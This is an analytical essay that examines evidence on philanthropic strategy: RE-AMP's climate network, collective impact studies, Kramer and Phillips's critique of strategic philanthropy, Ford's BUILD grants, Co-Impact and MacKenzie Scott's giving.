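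Of the rival causes, state policy is the one that RE-AMP may have helped bring about. Tierney reports that about 80 per cent of American electricity customers are served by a utility that has committed to cutting carbon, in some cases because state law requires it. RE-AMP's members lobbied for such laws. But separating the network's influence from everyone else's would require comparing the eight states with coal-heavy neighbours such as Missouri and Kentucky, from before 2004 onwards.

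Garfield paid for an evaluation of RE-AMP. *The State of Network Evaluation* (2014), by Network Impact and Center for Evaluation Innovation, sorts evaluations by whether they examine a network's connections, health or results, and it lists RE-AMP's under health. That category covers whether a network has enough money, whether its rules work and whether members achieve more together than alone. This is useful for a coordinator to know, but a network can be healthy even when cheap gas causes most of the change it seeks.

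### A moving target

RE-AMP's founding question concerned an 80 per cent cut in electricity emissions by 2030. By the time Curtis wrote her article, the goal was to cut all the region's emissions 80 per cent from 2005 levels by 2050. In 2018 the network changed the goal again, to eliminating emissions equitably by 2050. Each version was broader than the last, but moving the date from 2030 to 2050 also removed a deadline that the network could soon have missed.

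The original target of an 80 per cent cut by 2030 now looks out of reach. Carbon emissions from American power plants fell by about 40 per cent between 2005 and 2023. If the Midwest matched the national decline, it was halfway to the target with seven years left.

Since then the federal government has started to keep coal plants open. In May 2025, about a week before the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan was due to close, the Department of Energy ordered it to stay available. The Michigan Attorney General has asked the department for a rehearing and a stay of one of its later orders. Nationally, coal-fired generation rose in 2025. A president can therefore obstruct the closing of existing plants, the goal that received the first $2 million, more directly than the network's other goals.

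RE-AMP drifted towards the kind of funding it had set out to replace. *Better Know a Network*, by NNSI, a research group at Northwestern University, says the network had come to look like a funder of short-term advocacy projects, which fitted its mission but couldn't last. Managing so many projects for so many members also became hard. RE-AMP responded by supporting "state tables", groups that plan long-term campaigns within each state and can also raise outside money, and by updating its systems analysis. Kansas joined in October 2020, according to Hays Post's *Kansas joins the RE-AMP Network* (2020), but NNSI reports that membership has fallen from 174 organisations in 2016 to over 130.

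The McKnight Foundation, a donor to the pool, revised its strategy in 2017 in response to the growth of clean energy and "sobering climate math", according to *What's Next for Midwest Climate & Energy*. Nobody drawing a map in 2004 could have anticipated how cheap wind power would become, which is a reason to redraw maps often and perhaps to spend less than a year on each.

### The Democracy Fund's maps

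Garfield continued to use the method. In 2013 it invited groups to propose new networks of the same kind and received more than 60 proposals, according to *Building Our Collaborative Muscles* in Stanford Social Innovation Review. New Directions Collaborative's *Firestarter Stories* reports that a case study of RE-AMP directly informed the mapping at another group, Energy Action Network.

In 2017 the Omidyar Group, a set of organisations supported by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, published *Systems Practice*, a workbook on such mapping. A team using it first asks whether its problem is complex enough to need a map. It then lists the forces that help or hinder its goal, traces the causes and effects of each, and joins them into loops. Finally, it looks for places where people are already pushing for change, or where a change would spread. The process takes far longer than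 FSG's four-hour exercise, but it prompts a team to ask what happens next.

The Democracy Fund, which Omidyar started, published maps of this kind on Congress, elections and local news. It had become an independent foundation only in 2014, so it had few earlier grants to compare with later ones. The maps also covered fields where it already worked. A map of Congress can lead a funder to pay for better-trained congressional staff instead of another campaign for civility, but it can't show whether the money would do more good in local news.

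One of the fund's clearest changes came from the 2016 election, after which it made large grants to investigative newsrooms. It later rebuilt its strategy around an inclusive, multiracial democracy. Both decisions were about what mattered most at the time, and the loops on a map of Congress would have been much the same whatever the fund had decided.

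## Collective impact and the dispute over its results

By 2007 the members of RE-AMP had a common goal, working groups and a paid coordinator. In 2011 FSG's John Kania and Mark Kramer called this kind of arrangement collective impact and listed five elements it needs. These elements describe how a coalition should run itself, while the later six conditions describe what holds a problem in place.

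Suppose the shelters, landlords, hospital and housing department in the invented city with 6,000 homeless people adopt the model. They start with a common agenda, such as halving the number in five years, and agree on what is causing the homelessness. Shared measurement means they all count the same things in the same way, such as how many people lose their housing each month. Their activities should reinforce one another, so the hospital stops discharging patients to the street and the housing department holds flats for them. Continuous communication mostly means regular meetings. The fifth element is a "backbone", an organisation whose own paid staff call the meetings, keep the data and follow up with people who haven't done what they promised.

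*Building Impact* (Riehl, Henig and colleagues, 2019) examines how such coalitions work in American education. Kania and Kramer's main example was the Strive Partnership, a coalition that began in Cincinnati and northern Kentucky in 2006. The collective impact model offered the prospect of better results through better coordination, without much new money, and it appeared just after a recession had strained school budgets. Strive's leaders set up a national network, which grew to more than 70 members.

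The practice is much older than the name "collective impact", which dates from 2011. Riehl and colleagues found 182 education coalitions operating in January 2015, and nearly 60 per cent of them had started before 2011. More than half worked in a place with at least one other such coalition, and 12 per cent in places with four or more, although the method is meant to reduce duplication.

### Twenty-five initiatives, chosen partly for their results

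The main test of collective impact dates from 2018. The Collective Impact Forum, which FSG runs with the Aspen Institute, hired the evaluation firms ORS Impact and Spark Policy Institute to find out when the approach works. Six foundations, including Gates and Kellogg, paid for the study through grants to FSG.

*When Collective Impact Has an Impact* (Stachowiak, Akey and colleagues, 2018) discloses these ties. FSG's contract left the methods to the two firms, but two FSG staff sat on the advisory committee, including Hallie Preskill, lead author of FSG's review in California. Spark had written a toolkit for backbone organizations, had served as one itself and was working on a paper with FSG's leaders.

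The choice of sites weakened the study more than the ties did. The researchers began with 136 candidate sites, most of them nominated in response to a public invitation. They read about each site online and dropped those with too little evidence of having followed the model or changed anything. The 25 that took part were all at least three years old.

Twenty of the 25 showed a "population change", meaning an improvement among the people or places they were trying to help, such as higher graduation rates or more protected land. This is weak evidence about how often collective impact works, because the figure would be the same if those 20 were the only successes among all 136.

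The researchers then picked eight sites to visit. To qualify, a site needed top marks for having all five elements in place and for population change, plus at least some evidence that collective impact had contributed to earlier steps. Ten sites qualified, and the eight with the highest scores were chosen. The researchers concluded that collective impact "undoubtedly contributed" to the improvement in all eight, but they had already screened the sites for signs that it had contributed.

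The researchers had planned to visit six successful sites and two that ran the model well but achieved less. They replaced those two with more successful sites because they expected lack of time to be the main reason for failure and thought extra positive cases would add more confidence. The original plan was better, because a coalition that coordinated well for years and achieved nothing would have taught them more than two additional successes.

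Seven of the eight sites had also started before 2011, so their founders can't have taken the model from Kania and Kramer's article. The researchers counted any coalition that met the conditions, whatever it called itself. The study therefore offers some evidence about long-lived coalitions with paid staff, but much less about coalitions that foundations start after reading about collective impact.

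### How the researchers judged contribution

They used process tracing, which tests a causal story by looking for evidence that would fit it but not its rivals. For example, if a coalition claims it persuaded a school board to change a policy, minutes showing that the board had decided before the coalition met would count heavily against the claim.

For each site, the researchers mapped a causal chain from the five elements to early changes, such as trust between agencies, then to changes in institutions and finally to changes in people's lives. Eight to ten people from the site spent two and a half hours revising the chain and weighing its parts against other causes. The researchers also held two focus groups, interviewed the site's evaluator and read its documents.

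Stachowiak and colleagues rated every link on a four-step scale. The lowest rating means that a link is plausible but unproven. The second means that the link exists, although the result might have happened anyway. The third means that no rival explanation can account for the result. They call the top rating "doubly decisive" and describe it as extremely unlikely in work this complex, yet they gave it to 20 of the 48 links, which suggests that they rated generously.

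Most of the evidence came from people inside the coalitions, and a contact at each site chose who took part. Someone who has run a coalition for ten years knows it well but is poorly placed to judge what would have happened in the city without it.

Even with generous ratings, the evidence weakens at each step from collective impact to people's lives. It is much easier to show that meetings built trust than that trust led to fewer teenage births. All 14 links between collective impact and early changes earned one of the top two ratings, as did 9 of the 10 links between early changes and changes in institutions. Only 4 of the 8 links between changes in institutions and changes in people's lives did.

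### Three stronger cases and five weaker ones

| Initiative | Improvement | Main rival explanations | Could a rival explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth River Project, Virginia | Health of the river | Federal rules for the Chesapeake Bay | Unlikely |
| Home For Good, Los Angeles | Housing for veterans and chronically homeless people | Federal requirements for homeless services | Unlikely |
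| Milwaukee Teen Pregnancy Prevention Initiative | Births to girls aged 15 to 17 | National decline; more public attention to safe sex | Unlikely |
| Alignment Nashville | Graduation and readiness for college or work | High school redesign; new district leaders | Possibly |
| Colorado Consortium for Prescription Drug Abuse Prevention | Deaths from prescription opioids | Heroin prices; new guidelines for doctors | Possibly |
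| Communities That Care Coalition, Massachusetts | Teenagers' use of alcohol and drugs | State and national trends; schools' own programmes | Possibly |
| Connecticut Juvenile Justice Alliance | Young people in the justice system | Falling youth crime; a progressive state | Possibly |
| San Diego County Childhood Obesity Initiative | Overweight and obese children | Federal money; standard public health methods | Possibly |

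Stachowiak and colleagues describe collective impact as "necessary" in the five weaker cases, which contradicts their own ratings. They gave those cases a rating they define as meaning that the result might have happened anyway. A fairer summary is that the researchers thought the result unlikely without the coalition in three of eight hand-picked successes and couldn't tell in the other five. The Collective Impact Forum's summary omits this split and reports only that collective impact "undoubtedly contributed" in all eight.

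In Massachusetts the coalition itself reported that state and national trends accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the decline. Even the stronger cases look weaker when compared with the national trend. In Milwaukee the birth rate fell from 52 to 18 between 2006 and 2015. (The study prints these figures as percentages, but they are almost certainly births per 1,000 girls.) The national rate for the same ages fell by more than half over those years. If Milwaukee had only matched that percentage fall, its rate would have dropped to about 24, so the local effort can account for at most 6 of the 34 points. Six points would still mean 60 fewer births a year for every 10,000 girls, which could justify a good deal of coordination.

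Los Angeles adopted the priority list of Home For Good, the United Way homelessness programme. The study reports that homelessness declined at all three sites that worked on it, but the total count in Los Angeles County was rising sharply. The researchers examined only one documented improvement at each site, so a coalition could earn a strong rating for housing some groups while overall homelessness grew.

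The coalitions mostly improved results by getting more or better services to people. Of the 25 sites, 24 had added or expanded services, and at seven of the eight sites visited, the researchers had strong evidence linking new services or programmes to the improvement. In Milwaukee these were sex education and easier access to contraception. None of the 25 had systematically tackled the root causes of inequality. As with the coaching of foster children in New York, the coalition's contribution was getting a good programme widely adopted, which is valuable but falls short of changing the conditions that hold a problem in place.

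The study offers only weak evidence that the five elements themselves matter. Sites without population change scored 2.1 out of 3 for how fully they had implemented the elements, compared with 2.6 for the eight visited sites. The lower-scoring sites were also much younger, at five to eight years old compared with an average of 14. At most nine of the 25 sites had a fully developed shared measurement system, so at least 11 improved without one.

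### Eight school coalitions

Riehl and colleagues at Columbia University's Teachers College studied eight coalitions for the Wallace Foundation, which had helped to fund one of them, Say Yes Buffalo. They carried out more than 290 interviews and observations between 2015 and 2017 to learn how the coalitions worked. They didn't try to measure the coalitions' effect, but they did report how the coalitions seemed to be doing.

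The results were mixed. In Buffalo, where the coalition offers college scholarships and support services, graduation and college enrolment rose but basic measures of school performance proved hard to change. In Portland, Oregon, racial gaps persisted on many measures, though school discipline was a clear exception. Pupils in a Minneapolis neighbourhood programme were starting to do better in maths and English than other pupils nearby. Milwaukee's reading programme helped the children in it but was too small to affect the city's scores.

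Most of the coalitions supplemented schools with services such as clinics and counselling, and only a few tried to change the teaching. Riehl and colleagues reasonably wonder whether such services alone can raise achievement. They also think most of the coalitions reduced conflict over education in their cities, which may have had some value even where test scores didn't change.

Several of the backbone organisations cost as much as $1 million a year. Coalitions generally didn't pay for their partners' existing programmes, so an after-school club that joined hoping for a grant probably didn't get one.

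Shared measurement was meant to hold everyone to account, but it had little effect. The researchers had expected published targets to worry people when progress was slow, but some coalitions didn't report such figures, and those that missed targets had so far suffered no harm. Funders mostly gave them more time, which may have been sensible because the targets were often unrealistic. But a measure without consequences doesn't change which grants a foundation renews.

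Neither study compared cities that had a coalition with cities that didn't. A simple comparison would mislead, because cities with education coalitions often have more poverty and slower revenue growth than other large cities, according to Teachers College, Columbia University's *TC Study Suggests Cross-Sector Collaboration to Improve Education*. Coalitions could look ineffective just because they start in cities with worse problems.

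Choosing the cities at random would solve this, and researchers have done it with a similar model. They randomly assigned 24 small towns either to set up a Communities That Care coalition, the model behind the Massachusetts site, or to carry on as before. By the eighth grade, fewer pupils in the coalition towns had started drinking, smoking or breaking the law. These coalitions had to choose from a list of programmes that had already worked in trials, which few collective impact initiatives have to do. But the trial shows that coalitions can work and that researchers can test whether they do without relying on their members' opinions.

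### Kramer's case against strategic philanthropy

In 2024 Kramer, by then FSG's board chair, turned against much of what he had promoted for 25 years. He and Steve Phillips, a political writer and donor, argued in Stanford Social Innovation Review that strategic philanthropy, which tries to solve social problems through goals, plans and measurement, had been "astonishingly ineffective". Americans gave $55 billion to charity in 1980 and $485 billion in 2022, yet the poverty rate hardly changed and homelessness rose sharply.

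Kramer and Phillips included systems change in their criticism. Kramer wrote that FSG's systems-change strategies do improve outcomes, but at nothing like the scale needed. He and Phillips blamed three old assumptions, which they traced to the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie: that poor people can't solve their own problems, that rich people can solve them, and that charities can stand in for government.

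They want funders to put more money into unrestricted cash for poor people, voter registration and turnout, and groups in which poor families set their own goals and encourage one another. They also briefly praise collective impact for having no "predetermined outcomes", an odd description of a model built on a common agenda and shared measures. Milwaukee's coalition, for example, had set out to cut teenage births by 46 per cent by 2015.

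### What a flat poverty rate can show

Giving grew less than Kramer and Phillips report. They put the increase between 1980 and 2022 at 300 per cent after inflation, but consumer prices rose about three-and-a-half-fold over that period, so the real increase was nearer 150 per cent, or about 70 per cent per person. Giving was just under 2 per cent of the economy in both years.

Most of this money has little to do with poverty. By Kramer and Phillips's own account, nearly two-thirds goes to religion, universities, the arts, medical research and international causes. That leaves about $150 billion a year for all the problems they list, including climate change, housing and chronic disease. Much of that must pay for ordinary services, such as food banks, rather than strategic philanthropy. They give no figure for strategic philanthropy, let alone systems change, so they can't say how much money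 was spent on efforts that failed.

The federal government spent about $6.3 trillion in 2022, so the $150 billion comes to roughly two cents for every federal dollar. Even if charities spent it very well, a change in wages, rents or benefits could easily hide the effect.

The largest gap in the argument is the lack of a counterfactual. The official poverty rate was 13 per cent in 1980 and 11.5 per cent in 2022. If the 2022 rate would have been 13.5 per cent without charity, then charity was keeping nearly 7 million people out of poverty, but if it would have been 11.5 per cent anyway, charity was keeping nobody out. Kramer and Phillips's chart would look the same in both cases. They concede in a sentence that things might have been worse without philanthropy, then answer that philanthropy can't solve problems on a national scale, which is a different claim that few people would dispute.

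They also switch between poverty measures. The official rate counts cash income before tax and leaves out food stamps and tax credits, so it would not have shown any effect from the expanded Child Tax Credit either. When they praise the government for halving child poverty with that credit, they rely on a measure that includes such help.

Their comparison between countries has a similar flaw. They find that countries giving more to charity tend to do worse on social progress, and that Scandinavia does well with very little giving. But a weak welfare state leaves more for charities to do, so it could explain both the high giving and the poor results.

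Kramer and Phillips accept weaker evidence for their own proposals. Cash transfers have good evidence behind them, including randomised trials, but the case for voter mobilisation rests on anecdotes. They credit the New Georgia Project, a group with a $13 million budget, with raising turnout among voters of colour by almost half between 2016 and 2020. They say this elected two senators and made a $500 billion climate and health law possible. But turnout across the United States in 2020 was the highest in more than a century. In FSG's *Where Strategic Philanthropy Went Wrong Webinar Transcript* (2024), Phillips recalls telling the Georgia organiser Stacey Abrams that she had turned a $20,000 grant into $2 trillion of federal spending. The same reasoning would make almost any grant to the winning side of a close election look highly successful.

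### How cities can improve while the country doesn't

A programme can work very well without a visible change in national figures. Nurse-Family Partnership sends nurses to visit first-time mothers on low incomes. Kramer and Phillips report that it reaches 55,000 of them a year, while about 1.5 million babies are born to low-income families. If the visits halved the share of these children with some serious health problem, from 20 to 10 per cent, the share among all 1.5 million would fall from 20 to about 19.6 per cent, a change small enough for one bad winter to hide.

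Milwaukee's reading programme had the same difficulty within a single city. A coalition can also succeed while outside pressures grow, as in Los Angeles.

Some local success may come at another place's expense. Alignment Nashville helped its school district win a federal grant, which paid for the new high school programme that the coalition considers its main achievement. If the government had a fixed sum for such grants, another district went without. The three sites with the strongest ratings in the 2018 study put more emphasis on attracting money than the other five did. Better coordination may have helped them use that money well, but if every city became equally good at applying for it, the total available wouldn't grow.

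Kramer and Phillips are right that usually only governments can pay for a programme everywhere. But this is a reason for foundations to attempt systems change, since one of the main aims of such strategies is to change what governments pay for. New York's coaching programme for foster children spread this way.

### The replies

Jodi Nelson and Fay Twersky of the Arthur M. Blank Family Foundation replied in Stanford Social Innovation Review that they knew of no foundation that thinks it replaces government. Many try to unlock public money or fill the gaps it leaves. They also pointed out that strategic philanthropists had paid for the alternative. Google and the foundation Good Ventures gave early grants to GiveDirectly, the charity that did most to popularise cash transfers, and foundations fund its 12-year study of basic income.

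This is Nelson and Twersky's best point, because it removes the choice between strategy and cash. Their list of successes is less convincing. Kramer and Phillips were writing about American problems, but the list includes polio vaccination and COVAX, which delivered nearly 2 billion doses of Covid vaccine to 146 countries. Same-sex marriage is a better example, though they don't try to separate the foundations' contribution from everyone else's. They also chose their successes after the fact, much as FSG did in 2018.

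Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, was more irritated. In *Here We Go Again (and Again and Again)*, Buchanan (2024) counts four models that Kramer has promoted in 25 years, each presented as superior and often at odds with the others. In 1999 Kramer and Michael Porter of Harvard Business School urged foundations to behave like investment advisers and find a unique position. Kramer went on to promote "catalytic philanthropy", then collective impact, and now "empowerment philanthropy", which holds that business skill doesn't carry over to social change.

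Kramer was the founding chair of Buchanan's board and left in 2004 after vigorous disagreements between them. Buchanan is right that people should change their minds. He complains that Kramer doesn't say plainly what his own mistakes were, which matters to a foundation that reorganised its grants around one of the earlier models.

The 2024 argument also conflicts with FSG's triangle and its emphasis on mental models, which Buchanan doesn't mention. In the webinar, Phillips argued that donors had wasted years on think tanks and messaging because they assumed most Americans opposed their policies. He thinks most already agree and the obstacle is who votes and who holds office. The lapse of the popular health insurance subsidies in 2026 fits his view better than it fits the triangle. Kramer said he completely agreed with Phillips, yet their article also calls for work on "faulty mental models".

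Kramer also repeated his favourite example of success, describing how the Hilton Foundation brought the city and county of Los Angeles together. He said that 12,000 supportive homes were under construction. Eighteen months later, the homes funded by the city's bond, including unfinished ones, still totalled well under 12,000.

More than 2,300 people registered for the same event. At its start, FSG's chief executive, John Harper, said that the strategies the firm had advised clients to follow hadn't "resulted in the kind of transformational and systems-level change that's really needed". Consultancies rarely admit this in public. Harper added that communities had been telling funders to change for a long time.

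But he also spoke of "tremendous impact", and he named no client, strategy or result. His remedies were to plan with communities, fund groups of organisations together and measure whole systems instead of single grants. Collective impact had already called for much of this in 2011. FSG did not say that day which part of its earlier advice foundations should drop.

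## Longer and less restricted grants at Ford and Co-Impact

FSG has changed its model several times, but its advice to make longer grants has lasted. Other guides agree. *Embracing Complexity*, which Ashoka, a network of social entrepreneurs, published in 2020 with the consultancy McKinsey and several partners, gives funders five principles:

- adopt a systems mindset, which starts with deciding what system to change
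- support evolving paths, by funding people with a vision of a better system instead of fixed projects
- work in true partnership, with help that suits the recipient and little paperwork
- prepare for a long engagement
- collaborate with other funders and with everyone else working on the problem

The reasoning is that laws and institutions change slowly, so a one-year grant ends before anyone can tell whether it worked. Grantees also can't follow a fixed plan, because elections, price changes and opponents keep forcing them to revise it. They see the need for revisions before the funder does, so they should decide how to spend the money.

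Suppose a foundation pays lawyers in the invented city to win a ban on landlords refusing housing vouchers. The new city council is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. The lawyers have a 70 per cent chance of success with a friendly council and a 10 per cent chance with a hostile one. A campaign in the state legislature has a 30 per cent chance either way. With a grant restricted to the council campaign, the lawyers' overall chance is 40 per cent. With an unrestricted grant, they can switch to the state legislature if the council turns out to be hostile, which raises their overall chance to 50 per cent.

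The recipient could also spend the money on a cause it cares about more than vouchers. If it did so one time in four, the chance of a ban would drop to 37.5 per cent, which is lower than under the restricted grant. A flexible grant therefore works better than a restricted one only if the recipient knows more than the funder and wants roughly the same thing.

### Ford's five-year grants

The Ford Foundation committed $1 billion in 2015 to Building Institutions and Networks (BUILD), a programme that offered these terms to social justice organisations, and another $1 billion in 2021, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$2 Billion Later, Ford Scraps Its Institution-Building Program* (2025). Each grant lasted five years. *BUILD Developmental Evaluation* (Bisiaux, Dwyer-Voss and colleagues, 2022) reports that most organisations received between $1 million and $4 million, within a full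 range of $300,000 to $13 million.

Sources disagree on the number of recipients. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts it at 574 organisations in 47 countries. Three weeks later, *The Ford Foundation’s BUILD initiative is over — but its influence isn't* (Root, 2025) gave Ford's own figure as 350 in 30 countries. The higher count is probably right, since BusinessDay's *As Ford Foundation celebrates transformative impact of BUILD Initiative* reports that BUILD's director had spoken of nearly 550 grantees in 47 countries. That count implies an average of about $3.5 million per organisation, including second grants.

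According to Devex, a BUILD budget had two lines, one for general support and one for strengthening the organisation. Recipients chose what to strengthen, usually after a guided self-assessment. Ford also offered consultants and meetings with other grantees. The National Employment Law Project, which received $12 million, set up its first human resources team and hired fundraisers and advocates.

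So the money came with one restriction, which some recipients liked. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law told Ford's evaluators that it already had general support from other funders, but that spending it on its own management felt like taking money from its programmes. Having money set aside for management removed that worry.

The Ford Foundation reports that general support grew from a third of its grantmaking budget in 2015 to 80 per cent in 2022. BUILD paid out around $200 million a year and Ford typically gives away more than $500 million, so most of Ford's other grants must have become more flexible too. Darren Walker, then Ford's president, recalled that the finance department had resisted five-year grants and that programme officers had feared losing control.

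Ford changed its choice of recipients much less. Its staff picked BUILD organisations from existing grantees, without taking applications. Ford promised to put the "grantee in the driver's seat", yet 45 per cent of the organisations that answered an online questionnaire said they had no part in deciding the size, length or flexibility of their grant.

BUILD was based on the theory that stronger organisations achieve more. A funder can believe this without drawing feedback loops or ranking conditions.

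### What BUILD's recipients reported

Ford hired the Swedish consultancy NIRAS to evaluate the programme. NIRAS's *A participatory, iterative and adaptive developmental evaluation of the Ford Foundation’s BUILD* (2020) puts the first contract at about $3.6 million, which is under half a per cent of BUILD's first billion dollars. The evaluators surveyed all grantees in 2019 and 2021, interviewed 56 organisations in the first phase and 48 in the second, and examined financial statements. They had no baseline because they began about two years after the first grants, and they didn't separately verify each organisation's results.

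A second evaluation, *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025), surveyed the 289 organisations whose first grants dated from 2016 to 2019. Of the 110 that answered in full, 83 per cent said BUILD had contributed "to a large extent" to their ability to achieve their mission.

Flexible grants can help organizations respond to unexpected events. FUNDAR, a Mexican research and advocacy group, used its grant to support the parents of the 43 students who disappeared from Ayotzinapa in 2014, although it had never done such work. With a project grant for budget research, for example, it would have had to submit a new application or get the funder's permission. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, which fights for racial justice in American courts, had built up a reserve and kept its staff when Covid-19 arrived.

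The percentages are much less informative. About 91 organisations chose "to a large extent". The true share among all 289 could be anywhere from 31 per cent, if none of the organisations missing from the analysis would have agreed, to 93 per cent, if all of them would have. It is probably well inside that range, because renewed, refused and undecided grantees were equally likely to respond. But grantees who had been told that Ford would give them nothing more had the least reason to please it, and only five of them responded.

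Dwyer-Voss and colleagues also report that the share choosing "to a large extent" rose from 70 per cent in 2021 to 83 per cent in 2024. They take this as a sign that results need time, which is plausible, but the questions seem to have differed. The 70 per cent figure in the earlier evaluation concerns BUILD's support for institutional strengthening, and the next answer down was "to some extent". The 2024 question covered BUILD as a whole, and the next answer down was "to a small extent", so a grantee with a middling view could have moved up a category without changing its mind.

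The figures on financial resilience have a similar problem. The second evaluation reports that 85 per cent of organisations felt more financially resilient in 2024, compared with 76 per cent in 2021. But Bisiaux and colleagues gave the 2021 figure as 83 per cent for all grantees and 76 per cent for those in the Global South. If the second evaluation used the wrong figure, the improvement was two points, not nine.

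Financial statements are better evidence than opinions, but the evaluators had usable ones from only 22 organisations. They calculated how many months each could survive on its unrestricted cash and similar assets without new income. Seventeen of the 22 increased these assets. The mean gain was four months, but the median was only 0.9 months, so a few large gains account for most of the mean.

### A control group was possible

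Ford could have created a control group, although Dwyer-Voss and colleagues write that there "is no, and can be no, control group". Ford gave first grants to 141 organisations in 2016 and to 71 in 2019. If it had chosen all 212 at the start and randomly picked 71 to wait, those 71 would have served as a comparison group for three years, and every organisation would still have received its money. Comparing a Kenyan film fund with an American legal charity would be hard, but reserves, staff turnover and the ability to attract other funders mean much the same in both.

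Without such a comparison, the evaluators couldn't separate the effects of the package's parts. About 90 per cent of grantees said each of its main features (flexibility, length and money for strengthening their organisations) had a large positive influence. Bisiaux and colleagues concluded that long restricted grants or short flexible ones were unlikely to have achieved the same. They may be right, but they had no organisations with such grants to compare.

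The evidence for second grants is no stronger. Of the 32 organisations that had won one, 91 per cent said BUILD contributed to their mission to a large extent, compared with 77 per cent of the 26 still waiting to hear about further funding. Three more positive answers among those waiting would have raised their share to 88 per cent. The evaluators also point out that Ford's officers may have given second grants to the organisations that were already doing best.

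### Five years can feel like three

Uncertainty about renewal undid some of the benefit of a long grant. Some organisations began cutting back in the third year because they didn't know what would happen after the fifth, while others spent as if renewal were certain. The share of grantees who said that unclear prospects were disrupting their plans rose from a quarter in 2021 to 38 per cent by 2024. The share that called their BUILD-funded growth unsustainable rose from 16 to 30 per cent.

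Ford could easily have reduced this problem by telling grantees early whether they could expect more funding. The National Employment Law Project had a better experience because Ford's officers began preparing it for the end of the funding as soon as the grant arrived.

Ford then ended the whole programme. It stopped the second evaluation after one phase of data collection, partly because a change of president was coming. In November 2025 the Chronicle reported that there would be no further round. Walker said BUILD had done its work and that he wanted to let his successor, Heather Gerken, decide what came next. Ford told Root that Gerken strongly supports BUILD and that the foundation would pay the remaining $130 million. Amber Hamilton, who has run several American non-profits, objected that when a foundation changes its mind, the effects show up on its grantees' balance sheets, and other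 funders see them as a sign of risk.

### Co-Impact's bet on governments

Co-Impact, one of the partners behind *Embracing Complexity*, makes larger grants to fewer programmes. Olivia Leland, the founding director of the Giving Pledge, started Co-Impact in late 2017 with partners including Bill and Melinda Gates and the Rockefeller Foundation. Co-Impact says its typical grant is $10 million to $25 million over five years and comes with practical help.

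Co-Impact looks for programmes that already have good results and that a government could run. Before making a main grant, it generally pays for a design stage in which the charity and its partners work out how the programme would reach government scale. The fund can then decline after seeing a detailed plan, before it has promised five years of money.

In January 2019 The Rockefeller Foundation (2019) announced Co-Impact's first round, worth just over $80 million. It consisted of four grants of $10 million to $50 million and a smaller venture grant, as Devex reported. The five recipients were:

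- Liberia's National Community Health Assistant Program, which pays and trains health workers in remote villages and which the Skoll Foundation, another backer, named in its own announcement
- the Partnership for Economic Inclusion, which helps governments adopt the "graduation" approach, a package of assets, cash and coaching for very poor households
- citiesRISE, which planned a network of "Mental Health Friendly Cities" starting with Nairobi, Chennai, Bogotá, Sacramento and Seattle, according to Global Development Incubator's *Co-Impact announces inaugural five grants*
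- Teaching at the Right Level, which groups African schoolchildren by what they can already read instead of by age
- Project ECHO in India, which trains health workers by video

The round aimed to improve the lives of about 9 million people in five years. The grants come to roughly $9 a person, or less than $2 a year, which can't buy much schooling or health care. The plan therefore depends on governments to supply most of the money and staff.

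This is the riskiest part, because programmes often get worse when a ministry takes over. In India, randomised trials of Teaching at the Right Level found large gains when staff or volunteers from the charity Pratham ran the lessons. Early attempts to train government teachers in the method achieved little, because the teachers carried on with the normal syllabus. The method worked better once schools set aside an hour a day for it and supervisors checked on it. In Kenya, Tessa Bold and colleagues tested a programme that gave schools extra teachers on short contracts. Test scores rose where a charity ran the programme but not where the government did.

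The Indian history also supports Co-Impact's choice of long, flexible grants. A charity with a two-year grant for teacher training would have run out of money at about the time it learned that training alone didn't work.

The number of people reached isn't enough to judge whether Co-Impact succeeded, because a child can attend a government's version of the lessons and learn nothing. A useful evaluation would compare children's test results in districts that adopted the method early with those in similar districts that adopted it later. It would also need to estimate what the government would have done without the grant. Liberia launched its health worker programme in 2016, a year before Co-Impact existed, so Co-Impact deserves credit only for what its grant added.

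Here the theory did influence who received money. A funder that only wanted to give large, flexible grants to good charities would have had no reason to require a route into government.

### MacKenzie Scott's gifts without a framework

MacKenzie Scott gives with much the same flexibility, but without a systems framework. Scott, a novelist, received a large holding of Amazon shares in her 2019 divorce from the company's founder, Jeff Bezos. Her advisers have mostly vetted organisations quietly, and she then makes a single large gift with few or no conditions. Ngo (2025), in *MacKenzie Scott donates $19B since divorce from Jeff Bezos*, puts her giving at $19.25 billion to more than 2,450 organisations, an average of nearly $8 million each.

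| | BUILD | Co-Impact | MacKenzie Scott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual size | $1 million to $4 million | $10 million to $25 million | About $8 million on average |
| Timing | Five years | Five years | One gift, with little or no deadline for spending it |
| Restrictions | Part reserved for strengthening the organisation | A plan for one programme | Few or none |
| Other help | Consultants and meetings with other grantees | Support designed for each programme | None as a rule |
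| Idea behind it | Strong organisations achieve more | Governments can take good programmes to scale | Trust in organisations that pass the vetting |

The Center for Effective Philanthropy studied MacKenzie Scott's gifts for three years. In the first year it received answers from 277 organisations and interviewed 40 leaders (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2022). In the second year it sent surveys to 1,545 organisations, and few reported serious problems (*Fears That Charities Can’t Handle MacKenzie Scott Donations Are Unfounded, Study Finds*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023).

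The final report, *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), uses survey answers from 813 non-profit leaders and 243 foundation leaders. It also compares the 2019 to 2023 tax filings of Scott's recipients with those of similar organisations she had not funded, more than 1,000 in all. According to Ngo, 93 per cent of leaders said the gift had moderately or significantly strengthened their ability to fulfil their mission, and 90 per cent reported better financial health.

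The centre has an interest in the answer because it received $10 million from Scott in 2021. It left itself out of the survey, and a dozen foundations paid for the study, according to The NonProfit Times' *Research Documents Impact of MacKenzie Scott’s Giving*.

The tax filings give the study evidence that the BUILD evaluations lacked, but it is mainly about money. An organisation that has just received $8 million will look healthier than one that hasn't, whatever it does next. The filings are more useful for testing the common fear that other donors would withdraw. The Center for Effective Philanthropy concludes that the data don't support foundation leaders' worries about unintended harm.

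The filings in the study end in 2023, too early to settle whether recipients will face a "funding cliff", which Fortune (2025) describes as a large gap in revenue once the gift is spent. An organisation that received money in 2021 and spread it over five years would not run out until 2026.

### Is it just the money?

Scott's recipients and Ford's gave very similar answers. About nine in ten of Scott's reported moderate or significant help with their mission, and in 2021 the same share of Ford's reported some contribution or a large one. For financial health, the figures were 90 per cent for Scott and 85 per cent for BUILD in 2024. These figures don't show that Ford's consultants, self-assessments and reserved budget line added a great deal.

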